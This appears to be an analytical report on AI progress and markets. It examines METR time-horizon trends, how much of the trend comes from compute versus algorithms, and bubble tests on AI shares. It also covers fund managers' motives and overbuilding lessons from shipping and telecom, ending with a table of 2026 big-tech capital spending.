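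The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon, because many errors affect all models alike. If METR chose one-hour tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, but the ratio between an early model's horizon and a later one's would hardly change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Counting people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but no variation changed the doubling times by as much as 10 percent. The check could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and understate the growth in horizons.

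### Does the method favor straight lines?

shash42 also suspected that the steady trend came from the curve-fitting. Using only each model's overall success rate and a fixed β, without looking at which tasks it solved, shash42 could reproduce an almost identical trend.

A METR employee answered that other curves give the same exponential growth, and showed an example. Another reader estimated each horizon using only tasks of about that length, and found a similar trend with wider intervals. The METR employee suggested instead that the growth is exponential because task lengths in the set are spaced by multiples while models' overall scores rise by roughly equal steps, so each step up in score multiplies the horizon.

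This answers the statistical complaint but leaves open what a doubling of the time horizon means. As another commenter noted, Opus 4.5 scored about 75 percent overall and GPT-5 about 70 percent, yet Opus 4.5 had roughly twice the horizon. The scores alone would suggest modest progress.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) used data on 26 models to estimate how hard each of 228 tasks was for AI, and compared that with how long the task took people. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

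Their corrections mostly affect models from the GPT-4 era, and they do not dispute that growth has been exponential. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them to hours, the result almost exactly matched METR's trend. Projecting that trend is harder, because difficulty may not keep rising with length in the same way for tasks that take a week or a month. If it rises more steeply, the horizon will grow more slowly even if models improve as fast as before. If difficulty levels off again over some range of task lengths, the horizon could rise sharply without much improvement in the models.

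### Benchmark tasks and real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with complete instructions and require no knowledge of a particular company or its past decisions. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in a changing environment, than on less messy tasks of the same length.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark results with OpenAI's and Google's published data on their own use of AI. At 80 percent success, time horizons inferred from the Epoch index were 33 times as long as in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as in Google's. For the best model available on September 1, the index implied a horizon of 26.7 hours. Based on Naam's ratios, the horizon was about 12 minutes in OpenAI's own work and 9 minutes in Google's.

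Naam also lists replies from critics, who say that the index may be a poor way to infer time horizons, that some of the tasks people gave the models at work may have been impossible, and that the comparison leaves out Anthropic, which may be well ahead but has released less data. Other evidence still supports the general point. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

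The trend can still be useful despite such a gap. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at one doubling every 131 days, real work would lag the benchmarks by about 22 months. Investors would then be right that useful AI will arrive but wrong about when. This holds only if the gap stays the same size. Kwa and colleagues found that performance on messier and tidier tasks had improved at similar rates, which supports a fixed delay. Naam, however, reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would imply. If that continues, the delay will grow and revenue forecasts that rely on benchmarks will be too high, but four months of data from one company is too little to tell whether it will.

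### How much of the trend comes from spending

Capability trends also depend on money. AI companies have paid to train successive models with far more computing power. If the added computing power drove the improvement, the trend partly reflects past investment, and progress may slow when investment does.

Ho and colleagues separate the effect of computing from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that let a developer reach the same capability with less computing:

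capability = k × ln(training computing) + b

The number k sets how much a model gains from extra computing, and b rises as algorithms improve. The researchers estimated an average k of 0.168 by comparing larger and smaller models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, where the training methods were the same. The best models had been gaining 0.55 units of capability a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better algorithms accounted for about 0.30 of this, which is equivalent to needing about a sixth as much computing each year for the same result.

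That leaves about 0.25 units a year for computing, which in this formula means that training computing grew about 4.5-fold a year. If its growth rate halved, to about 2.1-fold a year (the square root of 4.5), while algorithms kept improving as fast as before, computing would add about 0.13 units a year and total progress would fall from 0.55 to 0.42. The table converts this into time horizons with Ho and colleagues' formula, in which each extra unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40.

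| Yearly growth in training computing | Capability gained per year | Doubling time of horizon | Growth in horizon over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 0.55 units | 4.1 months | 440-fold |
| 2.1-fold | 0.42 units | 5.3 months | 110-fold |
| None | 0.30 units | 7.6 months | 27-fold |

Halving the growth in computing slows progress by slightly less than a quarter, which might be hard to notice in the first year. After three years, though, the horizon is a quarter as long as it would have been on the old trend.

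These figures are very uncertain. The Llama comparison covers only 12 models, and its estimate of how much algorithms alone add ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, depending on which generation is used. Halving the growth in computing would slow progress by about 40 percent if the figure is 0.1, but by only about 5 percent if it is 0.5.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that many used far fewer, 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If the same is true across the industry, capability could keep improving quickly even if companies stopped making their training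 runs much larger.

But besides training runs, AI companies also need computing for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A cut in spending could therefore slow algorithmic progress too, contrary to the assumption in the example above. If growth in computing and algorithmic progress both halved, capability would grow half as fast and the horizon would double about every eight months.

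Some estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher than sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts it at 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. That figure measures how fast the computing needed to match an existing model's capability falls, and matching a capability may be easier than advancing the frontier. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a 60-fold gain would add about 0.69 units a year, more than the best models gained from algorithms and computing together. The catch-up rate is therefore a poor guide to how fast the best models would improve on a fixed computing budget.

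Reinforcement learning may have temporarily sped up growth in AI capability. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January revision, estimates that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on computing. For example, a company that spends 1 percent of its training budget on reinforcement learning can increase that spending tenfold by raising the budget 9 percent, but a company that already spends half must make its budget 5.5 times as large.

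AI could also speed up its own development. METR examined this at Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the main evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the finding is right, progress could continue to speed up even if spending grew more slowly, though AI systems doing research need computing power for their experiments, just as human researchers do.

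Growth in AI capability depends on spending, which in turn depends partly on investors expecting that growth to continue. shash42 suspects that METR's chart has influenced large investment decisions. An investor who buys AI shares because capability has been rising is relying partly on other investors to keep paying for the computing that makes it rise. If enough of them lose confidence, the trend could slow for that reason alone, and people who had called it unsustainable would seem to have been right about the technology.

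Past data cannot show how large this effect would be. Computing and algorithms have improved together for years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to AI progress. A period in which spending stalled while research continued would provide much better evidence, but the AI boom has not yet included one.

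## Have AI share prices risen by more than fundamentals explain?

Estimates of the fair value of AI shares depend so heavily on their assumptions that they can support either answer. Some economists therefore test whether prices have accelerated in a way that ordinary market movements rarely produce. These tests have given conflicting results for AI shares, and a real technology boom can produce the same acceleration as a bubble.

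### How the explosive-root test works

An explosive-root test looks for stretches in which a price grows faster than a random walk would allow. In a random walk, the next change does not depend on how high the price already is. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, developed the most widely used version. It rests on a regression, in which y is usually the logarithm of a price or of a price-to-dividend ratio:

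change in y = a + b × (previous y) + (effects of recent changes) + noise

If b is zero, y follows a random walk. If b is positive, the changes get larger as y rises, and the series is explosive.

If y takes the values 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, every change is 2, whatever the level, so b is 0. If y instead goes 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, each change equals the previous level plus 1, so b is 1. Because y is a logarithm, the first series describes a price that grows at a steady percentage rate. However fast that growth is, it does not set off the test unless it speeds up. In real data b is far smaller and noise obscures it, so researchers use a t-statistic, which is the estimate of b divided by its standard error.

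In a regression on fifty years of data, the crash after a two-year bubble would hide the bubble. Phillips and colleagues therefore run the regression on every stretch of consecutive observations above a minimum length and keep the largest t-statistic. With a minimum of 50 months, the 611 monthly observations from January 1975 to December 2025 contain about 158,000 such stretches.

A search this wide will find a high test statistic somewhere even in random data. To allow for this, the researchers simulate thousands of random walks, search each one in the same way, and find the value that only 5 percent of the highest statistics exceed. For 400 observations and a minimum window of a tenth of the sample, this critical value is 2.21. An older version of the test, in which every window starts at the first observation, covers far fewer windows and has a critical value of 1.50.

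They date an episode by finding, for each month, the largest t-statistic among the windows that end in that month. The episode begins when this statistic first exceeds its critical value and ends when it drops back below, provided the episode has lasted a minimum time. Each month's calculation uses no later data, so a central bank could run it in real time.

When Phillips and colleagues applied the test to US shares from 1871 to 2010, it flagged the dot-com boom and the periods around the crashes of 1929 and 1987. It also flagged the banking panic of 1907 and the crash of 1974, when shares were becoming very cheap. An accelerating fall fits the same equation as a boom, since the series 0, −1, −3, −7 also has a b of 1. *Testing for explosive bubbles* (2022) notes that the test can detect crises as well as bubbles.

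Phillips and colleagues also point out that a changing discount rate can make prices temporarily explosive without a bubble. They prefer the word "exuberance", which they say may be rational or irrational. Many later studies call an explosive stretch a bubble, which is looser than defining a bubble as a price above fundamental value.

### Which AI shares have had explosive prices?

*Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) applies the test, which Phillips and Shi helped develop, to the Nasdaq index and the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) from January 2017 to January 2025. The tests of individual companies controlled for market and industry movements. The paper finds explosive episodes in the index and all seven shares. In the period that began in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, it finds them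 in the index and every company except Apple.

Some of this predates the AI boom. All seven companies had explosive episodes at some point, and Nvidia and Microsoft had long ones between 2017 and 2021. In those years, estimated growth was only mildly explosive, and only for Nvidia and Tesla. In the AI period, every series was close to the boundary between a random walk and explosive growth. A follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2026), reports clear signs of exuberance in most of the seven, concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia.

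The standard critical values assume that volatility, the typical size of random price movements, stays constant, but AI shares move much more in some months than in others. When volatility jumps, a few large gains in a row can look like acceleration. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, built a test that allows for changing volatility and applied it to daily prices of 12 large technology and chip companies. For 2022 to 2026, the older test found explosive prices in 11 of the 12, and theirs found them in six. The table shows the main episodes they dated.

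| Share or index | Explosive episode |
|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips | From September 2025, still under way when the data ended |
| Alphabet | From October 2025, still under way when the data ended |
| Micron, which makes memory chips | From October 2025, still under way when the data ended |
| Nasdaq index, 1990s | April 1995 to September 2000 |
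| Nasdaq index, 2020–2026 | None |

The Nvidia dates are uncertain because charts in the same paper show the episode between January and August 2024. Palantir, Broadcom, ASML and Meta had shorter or weaker episodes, and Microsoft, Apple and Amazon had no sustained episode.

Sarkar and Wells chose a threshold for the start of an episode that about 10 percent of random series would cross. About one of the 12 companies should therefore cross it by chance. Six did, which is more than chance would explain unless the shares' random movements were closely linked. But when they calculated 95 percent confidence intervals for how explosive each share price had been, only Micron's lay entirely above the value for a random walk.

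They regard Nvidia as their clearest success, because its episode began after surprisingly good earnings in November 2023 and ended after the results of August 2024, when upward revisions to expectations slowed. But this timing is just as good evidence that investors were responding sensibly to profits, since the share price should then have accelerated when profits surprised them and steadied when the surprises got smaller.

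Sarkar and Wells call the end of a bubble episode a collapse, even if prices do not crash. They report that Nvidia's shares rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, two months after the collapse. An investor who sold when the test first signaled a bubble would have missed large gains, and one who waited for the collapse would still have sold too early.

### How a technology boom can cause a false alarm

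Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, show why correct prices can look explosive. In their model, a new technology raises dividend growth by an increasing amount for some years and then by a decreasing amount. Investors value these gains correctly, and there is no bubble. The technology's contribution to the log price is:

technology component = δ₁ + ρδ₂ + ρ²δ₃ + …

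Here δ₁ is the extra dividend growth in the next period, δ₂ the extra growth in the one after, and so on. The number ρ (rho) is slightly below 1, about 0.97 for yearly US data, so distant gains get less weight. The component grows as those gains get closer, because investors discount them less.

Suppose a company's ordinary business is worth a steady $100, and its new technology will bring in one large payment many years from now. Investors require a return of 8 percent a year, which makes the payment worth $20 today. That value grows by 8 percent a year as the date approaches, so the share price rises by 1.3 percent in the first year. Eighteen years later the payment is worth $80, and the price is rising by 3.6 percent a year. Price growth has sped up even though investors made no mistakes and received no news. A rational bubble also grows at the return investors require, so researchers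 cannot distinguish it from a distant payment by the shape of the price path alone.

Chen and colleagues simulated many markets of this kind, using figures typical of US shares since the Second World War. A test designed to give a false alarm 5 percent of the time gave one 93 percent of the time on prices with the long-run trend removed, and every time on price-to-dividend ratios.

The simulations show that an explosive price during a technology boom is weak evidence of a bubble, but they do not establish that 93 percent of bubble signals in AI shares are false. In the main simulations, the technology follows a fixed path that investors know in advance. False alarms also become more common as the technology's effect gets larger, and nobody knows how large AI's effect on dividends will be.

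### The dot-com boom and AI after removing technology

To correct for this, Chen and colleagues used a calm period to estimate how the inflation-adjusted Nasdaq index moved with three measures of technology: investment in information technology (IT), patents granted and productivity across the economy. They then used these measures to predict the index during the boom, and ran the explosive-root test on the gap between the actual and predicted index.

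| | Dot-com boom | AI boom |
|---|---|---|
| Calm period used for the estimate | 1975–1990 | 2006–2019 |
| Episodes in the ordinary test | May 1996; November 1999 to March 2000 | None in 2020–2025 |
| Episodes after removing technology | December 1999 to March 2000 | None in 2020–2025 |
| Test statistic after removing technology | 1.952 | −0.275 |
| Critical value at the 10 percent level | 1.918 | 1.810 |

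On this evidence, technology explains the brief signal of 1996 but not the last four months of the dot-com boom. But the dot-com result is fragile. It is statistically significant at the 10 percent level, not the usual 5 percent. It disappears if the calm period ends two years earlier or later, if the technology measures come from three or six months before, or if the test leaves out either IT investment or patents.

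The AI result looks more solid but shows less than it seems to. The ordinary test had already found no explosive episode in the Nasdaq between 2020 and 2025, so there was no bubble signal that technology could explain. Chen and colleagues describe AI as a case where the ordinary test signals a bubble and the adjusted one does not, but the ordinary test's signal in their 1975–2025 data came from the dot-com years.

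The ordinary test also barely detected the dot-com boom. Its statistic was 2.199, just above the 5 percent critical value of 2.175. When the researchers extended the data to 2025, the critical value rose to 2.239 and the test no longer detected the boom. It could therefore easily miss a milder one.

Window length may help explain why Basele and colleagues found an explosive Nasdaq during the AI boom when Chen and colleagues did not. The shortest window in the long sample is 50 months, so every window that ends in 2024 or 2025 includes the market's fall in 2022, which could hide an acceleration that began afterward. In monthly data covering only January 2017 to January 2025, the same formula would allow a window as short as about 18 months.

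Accounting for fundamentals changed the results for individual companies. The ordinary test found explosive prices at Microsoft, Alphabet, Tesla and Nvidia. After Chen and colleagues removed the part of each price that revenue and research spending per share could explain, the test found explosive prices only at Tesla and at Apple, where the ordinary test had found none.

### When spending counts as a fundamental

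IT investment is an awkward measure of fundamentals, because a bubble can increase it. High share prices encourage managers to spend and make it easier for companies to raise money. If AI companies built data centers because investors had become too optimistic, the method would count that spending as a fundamental reason for high share prices, and so would underestimate the bubble.

The size of the problem depends on how much weight the method gives to IT investment, which is much greater in the AI estimate than in the dot-com estimate. If the other measures stay the same, doubling IT investment raises the predicted Nasdaq by 37 percent in the dot-com estimate (a weight of 0.456) and makes the predicted index 4.4 times as high in the AI estimate (a weight of 2.141). The table uses these weights to calculate how much of a bubble would remain after the subtraction, assuming that the bubble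 affects IT investment but not patents or productivity.

| Rise in IT investment for each 1 percent of overpricing | Bubble left in dot-com estimate | Bubble left in AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 95% | 79% |
| 0.25 percent | 89% | 46% |
| 0.5 percent | 77% | None |

If overpricing of 10 percent led companies to raise IT investment by about 4.5 percent, the AI estimate would show no bubble. For the dot-com estimate to show none, the same overpricing would have to raise IT investment by about 23 percent.

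Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that such feedback can only shrink the bubble the test detects, provided it does not hide the bubble entirely. If the test finds a bubble, the true one must be at least as large, so the feedback does not undermine a positive result. A negative result shows only that no explosive growth remains after the subtraction. They therefore treat the dot-com result as conservative and do not claim to have shown that AI shares are free of speculation.

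As precautions, they also estimated the weights using data from before each boom, tried older values of the technology measures, and confirmed that share returns did not help predict those measures. In the most direct check, they left out IT investment altogether. The AI statistic then rose from −0.275 to 0.610, still far below the critical value of about 2. The absence of a signal therefore does not depend on counting IT investment as a fundamental. This is to be expected, since the unadjusted index showed no signal either.

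One check did give a signal for the AI sample, at the 10 percent significance level. It used nine measures, including interest rates and other economic conditions, and the researchers attribute the result to noise from the extra measures. They also found that the relationship between share prices and technology had changed over time in both samples, so weights from 2006 to 2019 may be a poor guide to what AI spending is worth now.

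Between 2020 and 2025, the Nasdaq was on average about 17 percent below the level the method predicted. Either technology shares were undervalued for most of the AI boom, or the method overstated how much rising IT investment should have raised prices. The explosive-root test cannot show which is true because it looks for acceleration, regardless of the level. It would not flag a share whose price stayed at twice its fundamental value.

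Using company revenue as the fundamental has a similar weakness. Wang and Chen report that data centers brought in $75.2 billion of Nvidia's $81.6 billion revenue in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, so about 92 percent of its sales depended on other companies' spending on computing. If those customers are building too much, the revenue will not last, but a test that subtracts current revenue cannot detect the overbuilding.

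### What happened to industries that doubled in two years

Greenwood and colleagues studied what happened after earlier run-ups instead of looking for acceleration. Of the 40 US run-ups described earlier, in which an industry's shares at least doubled in two years, 21 ended in a crash within the next two years.

An example shows how average returns could still be close to the market's. Suppose each crashing industry first rises from 100 to 130, the average further gain, and then loses 40 percent. It ends at 78, so someone who bought at 100 has lost 22 percent. If the market returns 15 percent over the same two years, the 19 industries that do not crash must gain about 56 percent on average for the group to match it. Someone who sold every industry once it had doubled would have avoided all the crashes but also missed these gains.

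Crashes were more likely than the industries' past volatility would suggest. After very large run-ups, the chance of a further 40 percent rise fell. Greenwood and colleagues found that rising prices also predicted crashes, but not low average returns, in foreign markets between 1985 and 2014.

Run-ups in which prices accelerated tended to end badly, so an explosive price may be a useful warning even though it does not prove there is a bubble. AI companies' fast-growing revenue is good evidence of demand, but sales growth did not help to identify which past US run-ups would crash. It had some predictive power abroad.

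By the summer of 2026, chip shares had risen the most. State Street's *Mind on the Market* (2026) reported that between the start of the year and July 10, the Magnificent Seven trailed the S&P 500 by more than 7 percentage points and a leading index of chip companies by nearly 80. Chip shares had therefore beaten the market by roughly 70 points in just over six months. Even if they had only matched the market over the previous year and a half, their two-year run-up would have been between 50 points, after which 20 percent of industries crashed, and 100 points, after which 53 percent did.

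This is only a rough guide, since the chip index is not one of the industries in the study and few past cases are closely comparable. But it does show a limit of the 2025 study by Basele and colleagues, whose data end in January 2025, and of the tests by Chen and colleagues, whose data end in December 2025. Both miss the gains that chip shares made in 2026, and Nvidia is the only chip company they tested individually. The episodes that Sarkar and Wells found at TSMC and Micron, which began in late 2025, fit the shift towards chips better.

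The tests also miss private companies, whose shares trade too rarely to provide the regular prices that an explosive-root test needs. Wang and Chen think only parts of the AI boom are bubbles, and they are most concerned about privately owned model developers, AI software companies with thin profits and speculative data-center projects. The large listed companies, which are the easiest to test, also have the strongest revenue.

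### Why investors hold shares they call a bubble

In Bank of America's surveys of fund managers from November 2025 to November 2026, many respondents called AI shares a bubble, but the managers continued to hold them. This seems to count against extrapolation, since someone who expects recent gains to continue because the outlook is good would have no obvious reason to call the shares a bubble.

It fits better with knowingly riding a bubble, which means holding an overpriced share in the hope of selling it before it falls. Suppose a manager sees a 75 percent chance that AI shares will gain 20 percent over the next six months and a 25 percent chance that they will lose 40 percent. The expected return is 15 − 10, or 5 percent, so holding the shares for six months can make sense even if the manager expects a crash eventually. Riders can also take some encouragement from history, since most run-ups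 that ended in a crash rose further before they did.

Extrapolation could still be part of the explanation. A second manager, impressed by recent gains, might put the chance of the fall at only 10 percent, which raises the expected return to 14 percent. Both managers hold the shares and may call them a bubble, but the second is mistaken if the true chance of a fall is 25 percent. In the bubble model by Barberis and colleagues, extrapolators also notice that an asset looks expensive but give more weight to its recent growth.

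Some fund managers may hold AI shares even though they expect poor returns. Clients often compare a fund with a market index, and a manager who owns no AI shares will fall far behind the index if those shares keep rising. In the first half of 2026, avoiding chip shares would have been very costly. A manager who sells too early can lose clients, but losses in a crash that hits every fund are easier to explain.

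The two answers may also come from different managers. If half of managers call AI shares a bubble and half own a lot of them, the two groups may not overlap at all. Only the individual responses would show whether the managers who see a bubble have reduced their holdings.

To separate the motives, a survey would need to ask the same managers repeatedly what return they expect from AI shares over the next year and over the next five years, and how likely they think a crash is. The answers should differ roughly as follows:

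| Main reason for holding AI shares | Expected return, next year | Expected return, next five years | Likely change after a strong year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | High | Not clearly low | One-year forecast rises |
| Riding a bubble | High enough to justify the risk | Low or negative | Five-year forecast falls as prices rise |
| Keeping up with an index | Possibly low | Possibly low | Depends on the manager's view of value |

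Asking managers whether AI shares are in a bubble does not show whether they are extrapolating or riding it. High one-year forecasts alone would not show this either, because a skilled rider should expect good returns while the bubble lasts. Researchers would also have to compare the forecasts with later returns. If managers raised their forecasts after good years, and returns then fell short of those forecasts by more than they did after bad years, that would suggest extrapolation. If managers saw the risk of a crash clearly and sold as it increased, they would look more like riders.

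The distinction affects how a boom might end. Extrapolators lose enthusiasm when gains slow, even without bad news. Riders watch one another, so they may all try to sell at once when they think others are about to.

### The sell-offs of October and November 2026

AI shares sold off in October 2026 and again in November. Modest changes in reasonable beliefs can cause large falls in shares whose value depends mostly on payments far in the future, so these sell-offs don't prove that prices had been too high. In the earlier example, a share that will pay $5 next year is worth about $167 if buyers require a return of 8 percent and expect growth of 5 percent. If they lower their growth forecast to 4.25 percent, the price falls by 20 percent, to about $133. The price falls by the same amount if they still expect 5 percent growth but require a return of 8.75 percent.

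Both camps had also allowed for a fall, so a fall would do little to show which is right. Grantham expected the bubble to burst within a few years, and the European Central Bank economists argued that prices would probably fall whether or not they were rational. Suppose someone who believes in a bubble had put the chance of a 20 percent fall within the year at 50 percent, and someone who thinks prices are fair but volatile had put it at 30 percent. After such a fall, an observer who first gave the two views equal odds should raise the probability of a bubble only to 62.5 percent.

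A quick recovery in prices would not show that the optimists were right. Greenwood and colleagues note that US share prices doubled after the economist Robert Shiller pointed out in December 1996 how high they were, and fell only much later. Their study counts a fall as a crash only if it reaches 40 percent, but even a fall that large does not show why the price fell.

The reasons for the falls would be more informative than their size. If companies reported weaker orders or profits, and analysts cut their forecasts enough to account for the lower prices, investors may simply have been responding to news about fundamentals. Extrapolation, or a rush to sell by investors who had been riding the price rise, would be a more likely explanation if the shares that had recently gained most fell furthest without a comparable change in expected profits.

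Investors' expectations after the falls would also help test whether they had been extrapolating. If they had, they should now expect lower returns from AI shares than they did in September, even though the shares have become cheaper. They should expect higher returns if they had instead come to require a higher return, as the rational account of technology booms predicts.

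## Does trend-following drive AI capital spending?

An investor who loses faith in AI can sell within minutes, but a company that has ordered $50 billion of chips still has to pay for them. Managers' forecasting mistakes may therefore do more damage than investors'. Studies of other industries suggest that managers often expect high profits to last longer than they do. It is harder to tell whether AI companies are making this mistake, because signed customer orders, scarce capacity and fast-moving rivals also give them reasons to build.

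### Finance chiefs' forecasts and their errors

*Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2016) used the Graham–Harvey survey of chief financial officers (CFOs) described earlier, in which CFOs also forecast the percentage change in their own company's earnings and capital spending over the next 12 months. It compared about 14 years of these forecasts, up to 2012, with companies' actual earnings and spending.

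When CFOs expected earnings to grow 1 percentage point faster, they planned to raise capital spending by about 0.6 points more. Within individual companies, the figure was 0.4. Companies mostly carried out these plans, with a correlation of 0.78 between planned and actual spending growth. CFOs' forecasts helped explain spending plans even with controls for share prices, borrowing conditions, cash flow and economic uncertainty. But controlling for the past year's stock returns cut the estimate for actual spending from 0.59 to 0.28, so share prices and CFOs' forecasts seem to reflect much of the same news.

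CFOs' forecasts of earnings growth were predictably too optimistic after good years and too pessimistic after bad ones. For each extra percentage point that companies had earned on their assets over the past year, earnings growth over the next year fell short of the forecasts by another 8.8 points. In the data on individual companies, the extra shortfall was about 5 points.

If a profitable year makes CFOs overestimate earnings growth by 8.8 percentage points, and each point adds 0.6 points to planned spending growth, companies would plan to raise spending about 5 points more than accurate forecasts would justify. This assumes that the forecasts cause the spending. A company that already plans to expand might expect the expansion to raise its earnings, but Gennaioli and colleagues argue that a year's investment adds too little to a company's capital to explain the result. A more serious weakness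 is that the period contains only two recessions, and CFOs in 2000 could not have known the pattern that researchers later found.

*Earnings Expectations and Corporate Investment* (Kothari, Lewellen and Warner, 2020) covered a much longer period, 1952 to 2016, and used data on profits instead of survey answers. Past profit growth and stock returns together predicted 44 percent of the variation in the next year's investment growth across US companies outside finance. A 10 percent rise in annual investment was associated with profits 13 percent lower over the following year and 18 percent lower over two years, the opposite of what we would expect if managers were investing because they correctly foresaw good profits. Professional economic forecasters did not fully anticipate the falls either.

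Delays explain some of this. A company may approve a factory in a good year and take two years to build it, so spending can still be rising after the outlook has worsened. Investment would then be high just before profits fell, even if managers had forecast sensibly when they approved the project. Kothari and colleagues found that investment responds to higher profits for up to six quarters and falls most at the end of recessions, as the economy starts to recover. Data centers also take years to build, so the same problem will affect any study of AI spending.

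*Long Term Expectations and Aggregate Fluctuations*, by Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, found a similar cycle linking stock analysts' optimism to investment. When analysts expected unusually fast long-term earnings growth from large US companies, investment boomed. Earnings growth then disappointed, and investment shrank one to two years later.

Poor stock returns after investment booms are weaker evidence of a mistake. Emery repeated a study by the economists Salman Arif and Charles Lee in *Sink or Swim?*, a commentary for Grantham's firm GMO, and found that high corporate investment tended to precede low stock returns in 20 of 23 developed markets. But when investors accept lower returns, capital is cheaper, so companies should invest more, and low returns should follow even if nobody has made a mistake. Emery's fund was also betting against US technology shares at the time.

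### Shipowners and their rivals' orders

Shipping is a good industry for studying overbuilding because ships are expensive, last for decades and arrive years after they are ordered. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, Greenwood and Hanson (2015) studied dry bulk ships, which carry cargoes such as coal and grain. When these ships were earning a lot, used ships became more expensive and owners ordered more new ones. Returns on ships were low afterward.

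Greenwood and Hanson explain this with a model in which shipowners make two mistakes. They expect strong demand to last longer than it does, and they don't fully allow for the ships their competitors will order in response to the same demand. When Greenwood and Hanson estimated the model, they found that fairly small errors of this kind made prices and investment swing much more than they would have with accurate forecasts.

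The second mistake can cause overbuilding even if everyone forecasts demand correctly. Suppose there are 100 ships and enough cargo for 110. Five owners each notice the shortage and order four ships, which seems cautious to each of them. Two years later there are 120 ships and still cargo for only 110, so shipping rates fall. If demand has also dropped back to 105 by then, there are 15 ships too many, five because owners misjudged demand and ten because they overlooked their rivals' orders.

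Some shipowners do very well out of such cycles. Maritime Professional calculated returns on five-year-old Panamax ships, the size once built to fit the Panama Canal. Investors who bought between 1998 and 2006 would have earned 20 to 44 percent a year, while those who bought in 2008 would have lost $82.1 million per ship. Demand was growing for both groups, but the later buyers paid boom prices. The calculation assumes that owners who still held their ships sold them in a weak market, so the late buyers might have done somewhat better by waiting.

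Companies can overbuild even when they pay attention to evidence. *Learning and investment under demand uncertainty in container shipping* (Jeon, 2022) models companies that are unsure how demand behaves and learn about it as they go. A run of strong demand leads them to revise their beliefs sharply and order more ships, so learning makes the investment cycle larger. An earlier version (Jeon, 2017) describes how container companies ordered many ships during the trade boom of the mid-2000s and received many of them after the 2008 financial crisis, when demand was weak. AI companies face similar uncertainty because they have only a few years of data on demand for large language models, so even careful managers might change their forecasts a great deal after one strong year.

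### Internet traffic in the telecom boom

In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid far more optical fiber than customers needed. One of their main justifications was the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and his AT&T Labs colleague Kerry Coffman examined the available data and found that traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but by 1997 was doubling only about once a year. Executives, journalists and government officials still kept repeating the 100-day figure for years.

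Over three years, internet traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 2,000-fold, while traffic that doubles every year grows eightfold. Even the slower rate was fast, and people who expected the internet to become important were right. But they wrongly assumed that a burst of exceptional growth would persist, and companies built networks on that assumption.

Few outsiders could check the claim because network operators published little about their traffic. AI companies disclose more, including cloud revenue, capital spending and the value of signed orders. But they disclose much less about how much of their equipment customers use, and low use would be the earliest sign of overbuilding.

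### Spending, revenue and orders in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026. The company figures in the table come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), except those for Microsoft's quarter, which come from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Microsoft's growth rate is calculated from the total.

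| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth in a year | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about 30% | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
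| All four | $210 billion | 84% | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

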